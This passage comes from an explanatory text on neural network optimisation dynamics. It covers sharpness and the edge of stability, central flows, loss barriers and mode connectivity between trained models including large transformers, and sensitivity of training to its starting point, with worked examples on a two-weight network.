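Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means 0 < λ < 2/η. If λ exceeds 2/η, the error changes sign at every step and grows. One such direction makes the minimum unstable, so gradient descent is linearly stable at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. If λ is zero, the factor is 1, so errors along a curve of minima stay the same.

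In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a minimum is w1² + w2², and each training step multiplies a small displacement from the curve of minima by about 1 − η × sharpness. With η = 0.2, minima with sharpness below 10 are stable. The minima (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all compute f(x) = x, but only the first two are stable. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 16.1 at (4, 0.25), which gives factors of 0.6, 0.15 and about −2.2. The stable part of the curve runs from about (0.32, 3.15) to (3.15, 0.32), and a larger learning rate shortens it. Every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2, so none is stable once η exceeds 1.

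Training can still converge after it starts near an unstable minimum. A run that starts at (4, 0.26), a hundredth away from the unstable minimum, has an output of 1.04 for the input 1. Over the next four steps the output goes to 0.91, 1.20, 0.57 and 1.95, and after seven steps the loss has reached about 17. The eighth step happens to land at (0.64, 1.33), and from there the weights converge to about (0.73, 1.38), a minimum with sharpness 2.4. The learning rate has moved the network to different weights that compute the same function as the unstable minimum.

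### Stability under random batches

SGD can stop moving only at a minimum that fits every example exactly. Near such a minimum, each step multiplies the parameters' displacement from the minimum by I − ηH_B, where η is the learning rate and H_B is the Hessian for the current mini-batch. This multiplier varies randomly with the mini-batch.

Suppose the two-weight network trains on two examples, the input 0 with the answer 0 and the input √3 with the answer √3. At the minimum (1, 1), the first example has curvature 0 across the curve of minima and the second has curvature 6. Their average is 3, so with η = 0.5 full-batch gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5·3 = −0.5 and halves its size at every step. SGD with one example per step multiplies it by 1 or by −2, with equal probability. About half the steps double the error, so its typical size after n steps is 2^(n/2) times the original.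 The average logarithm of the growth factor is the Lyapunov exponent:

½·ln 1 + ½·ln 2 = ½·ln 2 ≈ 0.35

A positive exponent means the minimum is unstable. As long as the linear approximation holds, full-batch descent shrinks the error about a millionfold in 20 steps, while SGD typically multiplies it by about a thousand. Every other minimum on the curve is steeper than (1, 1), so SGD is unstable at all of them at this learning rate. Full-batch descent is stable at those where w1² + w2² is below 8/3.

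Wu and colleagues (2018) began a line of research into which minima are dynamically stable under SGD. Chemnitz and colleagues present a later result by Chemnitz and Engel, who use Lyapunov exponents to characterise the stability of minima that fit every example. In a network with many weights, each training step approximately multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by a matrix. The order of these matrices matters, and the Lyapunov exponent is the long-run growth rate of their product.

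A negative exponent means that the error shrinks in a typical run, but the mean squared error over all runs can still grow. If the inputs instead give curvatures of 1 and 5 at (1, 1), the average is still 3 and full-batch descent still halves the error, but SGD now multiplies the error by 0.5 or −1.5 at each step. The exponent is ½·ln 0.75, about −0.14, so the error of a typical run shrinks. The mean squared error, however, grows by a factor of ½·(0.25 + 2.25) = 1.25 per step. After 100 steps, the typical error is less than a millionth of its starting value, while the mean squared error is about five billion times its starting value. This growth comes from rare runs that drew the example with curvature 5 unusually often. Only about one run in 300 ends with a larger error than it started with.

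For a real network, the linear approximation fails beyond some critical distance from the minimum, and a run that goes past it may never return. In the last example, the mean absolute error stays constant, since ½·(0.5 + 1.5) = 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the error ever grows K-fold is at most 1/K. If the weights start at a thousandth of the critical distance, at least 99.9% of runs stay within it and converge. The exponent therefore determines whether a run that comes close enough will probably settle, while the mean square is sensitive to rare large errors.

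Stability in mean square is the stricter condition. It implies that both typical runs and full-batch descent are stable. Typical runs can be stable even when full-batch descent is not. For example, with curvatures 1.9 and 7 and η = 0.5, full-batch descent multiplies the error by about −1.2 at each step and is unstable, but SGD multiplies it by either 0.05 or −2.5, and typical runs converge.

### The edge of stability

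Marion (2026) points out in *Edge Flow* that the stability of the final minimum is a separate question from how the weights behave during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) reported that the weights do not stay in the stable region, where the sharpness is below 2/η, throughout full-batch training. This contradicts the simple account suggested by the 2/η condition, in which training works because the weights never leave that region.

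Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) show a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. The network is a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer architecture of language models to patches of an image. It trains on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with squared error and η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200. At first the loss falls smoothly while the sharpness rises. This rise, called progressive sharpening, is common in neural networks and still has no theoretical explanation. The sharpness passes 200 around step 2,900, and the weights begin to bounce along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The bounces grow until the loss goes up. Then the sharpness drops quickly below 200, the bounces shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovers around 200 and the loss falls over the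 long run, with many brief increases.

A quadratic approximation explains the bouncing but not the drop in sharpness, since a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee found the cause in the next order of the Taylor expansion, in *Self-stabilization* (2023). Let the weights be at w̄ + xu, where w̄ is the centre of the oscillation, u the top eigenvector and x the current displacement. Writing S for the sharpness, the gradient there is

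∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the bouncing. The last term depends on x², so it is the same on both sides of the valley. Each gradient step therefore includes a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². Small bounces hardly affect the sharpness, but large ones lower it quickly.

The two-weight network shows the same mechanism. Finite steps shrink c = w1² − w2², as shown earlier, and larger errors shrink it faster. The minimum with a given c has sharpness √(c² + 4), so bouncing across the valley moves the weights towards flatter minima. With η = 0.2 again and a start extremely close to (3.2, 0.3125), where the sharpness is 10.34, the bounces grow until the output swings by about 0.25 on either side of 1. The sharpness falls past the threshold of 10 because the bounces are largest when it gets there. The bounces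 then die out, and the weights settle at a minimum with sharpness of about 9.65. This happens only once, because at zero loss no gradient remains to raise the sharpness again. In a larger network that is still learning, progressive sharpening keeps restarting the cycle.

Several eigenvalues can be at the threshold at the same time. In the Vision Transformer run, a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600, and the weights then oscillated in two directions at once. With several such directions, the details of the motion become complicated and often chaotic.

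### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues model the average path and leave out the individual bounces. In the expansion above, the term with x averages to zero over the oscillation, while the term with x² does not. If σ² is the average of x², the centre follows

dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

with one unit of time for each training step. The size of the bounces is still unknown at this point. To find it, they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η, and choose the σ² that keeps it constant:

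σ² = −2·(∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

This applies when gradient flow would raise the sharpness further. Otherwise σ² is zero and the weights follow gradient flow back into the stable region. The result is the central flow. Substituting σ² into the first equation removes the gradient's component along ∇S, so the central flow is gradient flow restricted to moving along the boundary of the stable region instead of crossing it. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ².

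The loss never rises along the central flow, so it is again a potential, now for the average path. It falls at most as fast as under gradient flow, because the central flow leaves out part of the gradient. The actual weights are up on the valley walls, so their loss is higher, by an average of σ²/η for one direction. In this model, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also determines which part of parameter space is accessible.

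One can check these formulas on the two-weight network with η = 1.2. The threshold is then 5/3, below the sharpness of every minimum. If the weights start equal and small, the central flow moves along the diagonal and stops at w1 = w2 ≈ 0.943, where the sharpness reaches 5/3, because reducing the loss further would raise the sharpness above the threshold. Actual gradient descent has an attracting two-step cycle in this region, in which both weights alternate between 1.140 and 0.731 and the output alternates between 1.30 and 0.53.

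| | Central flow | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Centre (each weight) | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Size of the oscillation | 0.272 | 0.289 |
| Average loss | 0.068 | 0.076 |

The loss at the midpoint of the actual cycle is only 0.008, about a tenth of the average loss at its two ends.

On real networks the derivation is a heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested three image architectures, including the Vision Transformer, and three sequence architectures, including a standard transformer that learned to sort. They ran each optimiser and its central flow from the same starting point. The two usually stayed close together, while gradient flow drifted far from the optimiser once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the network's outputs on individual examples, and the size of the bounces in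 each direction, even though the bounces look erratic.

The central flow approximation gets worse as the learning rate grows. At very high rates, training sometimes diverges halfway through, although the central flow never does. The approximation is also less accurate when there are large spikes or when the network has kinks, as ReLU networks do, and it usually works better for squared error than for cross-entropy. It covers only full-batch training. The test networks were small because the flow takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues expect the approximation to hold at larger scales, where other researchers have observed the edge of stability, but have not tested this.

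Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp rescales each weight's step as Adam does, and the sharpness after this rescaling also hovers at a threshold. RMSProp reaches this threshold even in a quadratic bowl, because the gradients shrink as the weights approach the bottom and dividing by them makes the steps longer. The oscillation then lowers the rescaled sharpness in two ways, by moving the weights to flatter regions and by enlarging the gradients. When they removed the first effect from the flow, the weights moved into sharper regions, the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly.

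### Following the oscillation itself

The central flow holds the sharpness at the threshold by construction, so it leaves out the overshoot when training first arrives there. Marion's Edge Flow has separate equations for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, and the direction turns towards the top eigenvector. The size obeys

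dx/dt = (S − 2/η)·x

where one training step takes η units of time. Bounces grow above the threshold and shrink below it, and their effect on the centre brings the sharpness back. The model therefore produces the regulation at 2/η that the central flow assumes. It also reproduces the first overshoot of the sharpness and the fading swings that follow, along with the accompanying spikes in the loss. Simulating it costs about three times as much as gradient descent, since each step needs two gradients and one product of the Hessian with a vector.

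Edge Flow has to start from a small positive x, because a bounce of size zero can never grow. In real training, rounding errors provide this small starting value. Regis and Chewi (2026) measured its importance in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. While the sharpness is below the threshold, the alternating part of the motion shrinks exponentially, and in exact arithmetic it would become so small that it would need many extra steps to grow back. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding keeps it at around 10⁻⁸, so the bounces become visible sooner. Marion found that deliberately raising this minimum size makes the regulation start earlier, which helps against the spikes.

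Regis and Chewi also repaired a model of their own. Their earlier rod flow treats two consecutive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod whose midpoint and length change smoothly. Marion had shown that it failed when training first reached the edge. The cause was that the length of the rod included the slow drift of the weights as well as the bouncing, and at the onset the two are of similar size. The new version tracks only the part that alternates from step to step. Regis and Chewi derive it from the edge coupling, a function of two settings of the weights that Litman introduced in 2026:

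A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting the derivative of A with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), which is the gradient descent step from w to w′. Doing the same for w′ gives the step back from w′ to w. The critical points of A are therefore exactly the fixed points and two-step cycles of gradient descent. The cycle at η = 1.2 is a critical point of A, although it doesn't correspond to any critical point of the loss.

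The rod flow and the central flow turn out to be averages over different lengths of time. The bounces change sign at every step, their size and the sharpness regulate each other over many steps, and the centre drifts more slowly still. The rod flow averages out only the changes of sign. For a single direction with small bounces of size a, it reduces to two equations for a and the excess e = ηS − 2:

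da/dt = e·a
de/dt = −η²·(∇S · ∇L + ½a²·|∇S|²)

These resemble predator-prey equations, because excess sharpness makes the bounces grow and the bounces then reduce the excess. Over one cycle, e averages zero and a² averages the σ² of the central flow. With two directions at the threshold, the rod points in only one direction at a time but swings between the two. Its average over 250 steps came close to the central flow's covariance matrix. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 roughly means unrelated, the distance was 0.06 for this average, compared with 0.69 for a single step.

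Regis and Chewi compared the models on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, with about 31,000 to 157,000 weights. They trained each network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full batches and squared error. For gradient descent, every model of the edge, including Edge Flow, stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than gradient flow. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, the rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best model. On the Vision Transformer, the edge models were all within a factor of two, with the central flow slightly ahead. Errors grew when more directions became critical. On the fully connected network, they rose about tenfold with the second direction and doubled with the third.

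The new derivation also gives flows for optimisers with momentum, which the original central flows did not cover. Heavy-ball momentum replaces the gradient with a running average in which the previous average has weight β. If the gradient alternates in sign, most of it cancels in this average, so training tolerates much higher curvature. The threshold becomes

2(1 + β) / (η(1 − β))

or 38/η for the usual β = 0.9, which is 19 times as high as without momentum. Adam has the same threshold for its rescaled sharpness. In the experiments with Adam, Regis and Chewi used standard settings, and the rescaled sharpness hovered within a few percent of 38/η on all three networks. The central flow and the rod flow stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the real path than a flow without oscillations on the fully connected network and the Vision Transformer, and about six times closer on the convolutional network.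 They have not proved that the flows stay close to training in general. None of these tests involved a language model or random batches.

### What "settling in a minimum" can still mean

At the edge of stability, the weights do not settle while the learning rate stays fixed, though their average may. The central flow, which tracks this average, stops where the gradient is zero or where moving downhill would take it out of the stable region. In the second case, the average rests at a point that is not a minimum of the loss, and the weights keep bouncing around it. The two-step cycle at η = 1.2 is a compact attractor in the strict sense, but it contains no minimum.

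Where training comes to rest depends on the learning rate. If η drops from 1.2 to 0.5 in the two-weight network, the threshold rises from 5/3 to 4, so the minimum (1, 1) becomes stable and the weights converge to it. In a larger network, a lower learning rate shrinks the existing bounces and lets training enter sharper regions, so the average path can start moving again. Because practitioners often lower the rate towards the end of training or average the weights over recent steps, a finished network is more likely to lie near the valley floor than on its walls. Cohen and colleagues compare the loss along the central flow with the loss after either procedure. A small final loss does not show that the same weights would be stable if training resumed at a higher rate.

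Mini-batch training also favours flatter regions, and more strongly than full-batch training does, but it is not known whether SGD oscillates around a single predictable curve. The stochastic differential equation from the previous section does not answer this question. As the batch grows to the full data set, the equation's noise vanishes and it becomes gradient flow, which describes training at the edge of stability poorly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a smooth equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if none can predict the path of the weights.

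## What counts as one basin

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts end up with different weights. Whether they lie in the same basin depends on how "basin" is defined, and researchers use at least three definitions.

### Three definitions

Two points share a basin of attraction if a stated training process takes both to the same attractor, however high the loss at either point.

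*Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) defines the low-loss space as all weight settings whose loss is at most a chosen threshold. Two networks are in the same connected region if some path, however curved, joins them without leaving that space. This definition doesn't depend on any process, such as training.

Linear connection is stricter, because it allows only the straight line between the two networks. Its usual measure is the loss barrier, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) credits to Entezari and colleagues:

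B(θₐ, θ_b) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [ L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − λL(θₐ) − (1 − λ)L(θ_b) ]

The subtracted terms interpolate between the two endpoint losses, so B is the greatest height of the loss above that interpolation. Researchers call two networks linearly connected if B is close to zero.

In the two-weight network, take the minima (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Both have a positive sum of weights, so they are in the same basin of gradient flow. They also lie on the same branch of the curve of minima, so they share a low-loss region at every threshold. The straight line between them, however, leaves the curve. At its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product of the weights is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.158. For two minima (a, 1/a) and (b, 1/b) on the positive branch, the barrier is

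B = (a − b)⁴ / (32a²b²)

| Pair of points | Same basin of gradient flow | Same region of loss ≤ 0.1 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) | yes | yes | 0.158 |
| (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) | yes | yes | 0.008 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | no | no | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) | no | neither point is in one | 0.01 |

The last pair has almost no barrier, because the loss is about 0.49 at both points and 0.5 between them, yet gradient flow takes the two points to opposite branches.

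Linear connection also fails to divide the minima into separate groups. If a barrier below 0.01 counts as a connection, (1, 1) is connected to both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but those two are not connected to each other. Low-loss regions do divide the minima into separate groups, but the number of groups depends on the loss threshold. The two-weight network has two regions when the threshold is below ½, one around each branch, and they meet at the saddle and become one when it reaches ½.

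(The term has other uses too. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, measure an "attraction basin" in weight space by the amount of random noise that lowers classification accuracy to 50%. That is a measure of tolerance and does not depend on where training ends.)

### Curved paths and early splits

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. showed that curved paths of nearly constant loss can join separately trained networks. According to Tian et al., Draxler's method starts with a straight line between two networks and repeatedly bends it to lower the loss at intermediate points. The method does not always find a continuous low-loss path.

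A simple curved path has one adjustable bend point θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

The bend point (0.75, 0.75) makes the path between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) pass through the minimum (1, 1). The highest loss on this path is about 0.00012, less than a thousandth of the highest loss on the straight line. In a large network, one trains the bend point to lower the loss along the path. If this succeeds, it proves that low-loss weights exist between the two networks, but ordinary training may never reach them.

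According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), Frankle and colleagues were the first to study the straight line between trained networks, in 2020. They copied a network partway through training and continued training the copies with different random mini-batches. If they copied the network too early, the copies could end with a barrier between them. Copies made after a certain point in training stayed linearly connected.

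The two-weight network has a similar point. While w1 + w2 is close to zero, mini-batch noise can change its sign in one copy but not the other. The copies then end on opposite branches, with a barrier of at least ½ between them. Once the sum is far from zero, the same amount of noise cannot separate the copies.

### Matching neurons

Some barriers separate networks that compute the same function. For example, there is a barrier between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but swapping the two weights of the second network makes it identical to the first without changing its function, so the barrier disappears.

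In larger networks, the corresponding operation is usually a permutation of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first neuron takes x₁ as input and has output weight 1, and the second takes x₂ and has output weight −1. Swapping the order of the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but halfway between the two parameter settings both output weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

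Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in neuron order account for the barriers between networks trained with SGD, and that suitable permutations would place all these networks in one linearly connected basin. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three practical ways to search for the permutation. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights and needs no data. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. The third method adjusts the permutation to lower the loss between the networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work removed the barrier between modified ResNets, a common type of image classifier. It also notes that the conjecture has been hard to prove and that later work tests it mainly by experiment.

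Wide networks may not need to be permuted before averaging. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that averages of separately trained, unpermuted networks improve steadily as the networks get wider, and eventually perform as well as the originals.

Permutations do not remove every barrier, because minima can also differ by a rescaling of the weights. In the two-weight network, the minima (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) have a barrier of about 300 between them, and more extreme pairs can have arbitrarily high barriers. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier is also unbounded for a class of multi-layer regression networks, even when neurons in the first two layers can be permuted. It suggests that experiments still find low barriers because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

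The two-weight network supports this explanation. As the previous section showed, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only at minima with sharpness below 2/η. The barrier between two such minima on the same branch is at most (2/η − 2)²/32, which is 2 for η = 0.2 and 0.125 for η = 0.5.

### Barriers between transformers

Transformers allow more weight changes that preserve the network's function than simpler networks do. Each attention head multiplies its query weights by its key weights, so applying an invertible matrix to one and cancelling it in the other has no effect, much like doubling w1 and halving w2. The residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, can also be rotated if every layer's weights are rotated accordingly. The normalisation step depends only on the length of that vector, which a rotation preserves.

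Theus and colleagues used these additional symmetries to align separately trained transformers. They started from weight matching, then trained the rotation and the permutations to lower the loss of mixtures of the two networks. For six-layer Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, plain averaging gave a barrier of 1.69, and learned matching with rotations reduced it to 0.00. When they allowed only permutations of the residual stream, a barrier of 0.45 remained. For two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

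*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to published models of up to about 7 billion weights. Li and Shen kept the permutations from weight matching fixed and trained the continuous transformations of both networks at once. They measured the highest loss on the line minus the average of the two endpoint losses.

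| Networks | Data for the barrier | Before matching | After matching | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Vision Transformers | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2-style models | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-160M | WikiText | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
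| OLMo-7B | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

Before matching, the model at the midpoint between the two large Vision Transformers classified about 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After matching, accuracy along the line between them never fell below 69%, compared with 86% and 83% at the endpoints. Size alone does not determine the result, since the barrier between the two OLMo models remained much higher than the barrier between Pythia models of similar size.

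The low values for Pythia need careful interpretation because Li and Shen trained the matching on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other text from the same collection. The transformations leave the endpoints' functions unchanged, so they cannot improve the endpoints, but they can adapt the mixtures to WikiText and seem to have done so. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity (e raised to the loss per token) was about 13 at both endpoints, 9.7 and 9.8 a tenth of the way in from either side, and 15.7 in the middle. The loss rises by about 0.48 from either dip to the middle, more than twice the reported barrier.

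A remaining barrier is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a better alignment. Li and Shen prove that transforming both networks allows no alignments beyond those available by transforming only one. But training both transformations lowered the barrier between two mid-sized Vision Transformers from 1.05 to 0.82, because the optimiser found a better solution. The measured value is therefore an upper limit on the lowest barrier that these symmetries allow, and the barrier of 1.53 between the two OLMo models does not prove that they are in separate basins.

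### How connected the low-loss region is

Extra neurons can join regions that are separate in a smaller network. Give the two-weight network a second hidden neuron, so that

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)·x

where u holds the input weights and v the output weights. The loss is zero wherever u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1. Start with u = v = (1, 0) and rotate both vectors together by half a turn, to u = v = (−1, 0). The sum stays at 1 throughout, so a path of zero loss now joins two settings that correspond to opposite branches of the smaller network. The straight line between them still passes through the origin, where the loss is ½.

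The basins of gradient flow merge too. Gradient flow converges to the saddle at the origin only if it starts at a point where u + v = 0. These points form a plane, which cannot divide four-dimensional space in two. All other starting points lead to the same connected set of minima.

Tian and colleagues looked for such paths in trained networks. Their algorithm moves a network a short way towards the target, rescales the weights of each layer to restore their variance, and trains for a few steps to bring the loss back down. It repeats this until the network is close to the target. They ran it 200 times on LeNet5, a small digit classifier. They also ran it on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, 40 times on ResNet18 and 10 times on a compact transformer. The training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout these runs.

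They conclude from this that the low-loss region is a single connected space, but this goes beyond the evidence. The experiments joined networks trained with the same recipe, and the algorithm failed from some sharp minima, including those of ResNet18 networks trained with Adam. Paths from those minima may still exist, but the successful searches only joined typical endpoints, so they do not show that the whole region is connected.

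They also found that the low-loss region has as many dimensions as the parameter space, and inferred that no parameter is redundant in it. But the number of dimensions follows from the definition of the region, whether or not any parameter is redundant. If the loss is continuous and below the threshold at some point, it is also below the threshold in a small ball around that point. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip with positive area, although one weight would be enough to compute the function.

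### Whether a shared basin means shared behaviour

Networks can fit the same training data in different ways. For example, an image classifier may recognise an object by its shape or by the background that usually appears with it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) asked whether low-loss paths join networks that differ in this way. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact.

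To produce dissimilar networks, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, placed so that its position gave away the correct class. ResNet18 networks trained on these images relied on the box, and their accuracy fell sharply when its position was random. Randomizing the position did not affect networks trained without boxes. The researchers easily found curved paths of low loss between the two types of network, but no straight ones, even after permuting the neurons. None of the paths preserved the way the networks made their predictions.

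Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains between two networks after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture, the networks must use different mechanisms. Symmetries have to be allowed for because (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function despite the barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues considered only permutations, and expected other symmetries to matter little for networks trained with SGD. That expectation does not hold in general, since in the later results on transformers, rotations removed a barrier that permutations had left in place.

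The converse does not hold. Suppose a linear classifier computes w_s·s + w_b·b, where s stands for the shape and b for the background, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is s. If shape and background always agree in the training data, the loss is

L = ½(w_s + w_b − 1)²

The classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape, and the one with weights (0, 1) uses only the background. The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between the two weight vectors, so the barrier is zero. But the two classifiers give opposite answers for an image with s = 1 and b = −1.

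A network can therefore keep a low loss on one data set while its performance on other data changes a lot. The test loss rose along some of the paths that Tian and colleagues found for ResNet18, while the training loss stayed low. Li and Shen tested their matched language models on questions about science and everyday reasoning. The barrier between the two Pythia-1B models was only 0.23 on WikiText, but mixtures of them answered 64% of the SciQ science questions correctly, compared with 84% for the original model. Li and Shen note that they did not train the matching on such questions, and that more training might narrow the gap.

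### The same outputs, different learning

Even two networks that give the same output for every possible input can respond differently to further training. Take the minima (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), which both compute f(x) = x and have a barrier of only 0.008, and change the correct answer for the input 1 from 1 to 2. Under gradient flow, the output p = w1·w2 changes at the rate

dp/dt = (w1² + w2²)·(2 − p)

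The initial rate is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second. The current output depends on the weights only through the product w1·w2, but the sum w1² + w2² determines how fast the output changes.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found the same effect in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Four vectors describe each network: m for the input, u and v for the recurrent connections, and z for the output. If the units are linear, the output depends only on the four dot products z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u. Six other quantities (m·u, z·v and the squared lengths of the four vectors) don't affect the output, but they affect how gradient descent changes those four dot products.

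Ger and Barak built two such networks with the same four visible products but different values of the six invisible quantities. The networks had identical activity and outputs, even with noisy inputs. The researchers then trained both to imitate a filter that smooths a random signal. One network's loss plateaued before falling, while the other's fell without a plateau. The equations for the ten quantities predicted both curves.

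The invisible quantities can also preserve traces of earlier training, depending on the learning rule. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then on a second, and then on the first again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. They returned because of a conservation law like the one for c = w1² − w2² in the two-weight network, where gradient flow back to the old task also restores the old weights. Adam and random errors in the training labels each broke the law and made the invisible quantities drift.

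In networks with nonlinear units, traces remained even without such changes. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identically initialised networks, using their equations for the ten quantities. One network in each pair learned to store a signal and the other to add up its inputs, and both then learned the same third task. With a little noise added to the measurements, a simple classifier could identify each network's first task from the invisible quantities, but did no better than chance with the visible ones.

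These results cover recurrent networks with a very simple pattern of connections, and the nonlinear theory also assumes that the weights keep a roughly Gaussian distribution. Nobody has yet identified a similarly short list of invisible quantities for a large transformer, so we cannot yet predict from its weights how fast it would learn a new task.

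## How far the starting point determines the outcome

For the two-weight network under gradient flow, the starting values of w1 + w2 and w1² − w2² determine where training ends. A small error in measuring the starting point causes only a small error in the predicted endpoint, unless the starting point is very close to the line w1 + w2 = 0. Training can be far more sensitive to the starting point when the steps are large or the network is large. How much this sensitivity limits prediction depends on where the diverging paths end and how the basins of attraction are arranged.

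### Diverging paths, fractal borders and riddled basins

Two training runs can diverge and still end at equivalent solutions. The earlier run of the two-weight network with η = 0.2 started at (4, 0.26) and ended near (0.73, 1.38). Another run started at (4, 0.261) and ended near (0.85, 1.18). The distance between the runs grew from 0.001 to about 0.23, but both trained networks compute f(x) = x.

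When paths can reach different attractors, what matters is how close the start is to a border between basins. Let f(ε) be the probability that two runs whose starts differ by ε end at different attractors. If the border is smooth, like the line w1 + w2 = 0, only starts within a distance of about ε from it are in doubt, so halving ε halves f. A fractal border has folds or gaps at every scale, and f then falls more slowly:

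f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The uncertainty exponent φ is 1 for a smooth border and between 0 and 1 for a fractal one. Halving f requires knowing the starting point 2^(1/φ) times more precisely.

The Cantor set, a simple example, is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 3⁻ⁿ, with a total length of (2/3)ⁿ. If the Cantor set forms the border between basins, setting ε = 3⁻ⁿ gives φ = 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.37, so halving f takes about 6.5 times the precision. Almost every starting point still has a small neighbourhood in which all points lead to the same attractor, because the border has zero length.

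In a riddled basin, no start has such a neighbourhood. However close one looks, some of the nearby starts, filling a positive volume, lead elsewhere. A map with two coordinates shows how this can happen:

x → 2x, without its whole-number part
y → 1.5y if x ≥ ½, and y → 0.5y if x < ½

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and y is the distance from the line y = 0. We assume that a path that reaches y = 1 never returns. The motion of x is chaotic because every step doubles small differences in x, and successive binary digits of x determine whether y grows or shrinks at each step. The growth factors have the same sizes as in the earlier SGD example with curvatures 1 and 5, so the Lyapunov exponent is again about −0.14 and typical paths approach the line. Fewer than one in a thousand paths that start at y = 0.001 escape.

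The escaping starts are few, but they lie arbitrarily close to every start that approaches the line, because after any number of initial binary digits, x can continue with a run of ones long enough to carry y up to 1. The line is an attractor in Milnor's sense, but it is not Lyapunov stable. For very small ε, the uncertainty exponent of this map approaches 0.05, so halving f requires making ε about a million times smaller.

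### Changing a single weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how sensitive real training is to small perturbations once all randomness is removed. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. Then they trained both copies to the end on the same mini-batches, in the same order and with the same random alterations to the images, so that only the perturbation could cause a difference. They then measured the loss barrier between the two trained networks.

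Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights reliably led to large barriers. Changing a single weight was enough. After only 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, at 10% of the initial scale, still produced barriers. The direction of the perturbation made little difference at the start but mattered later.

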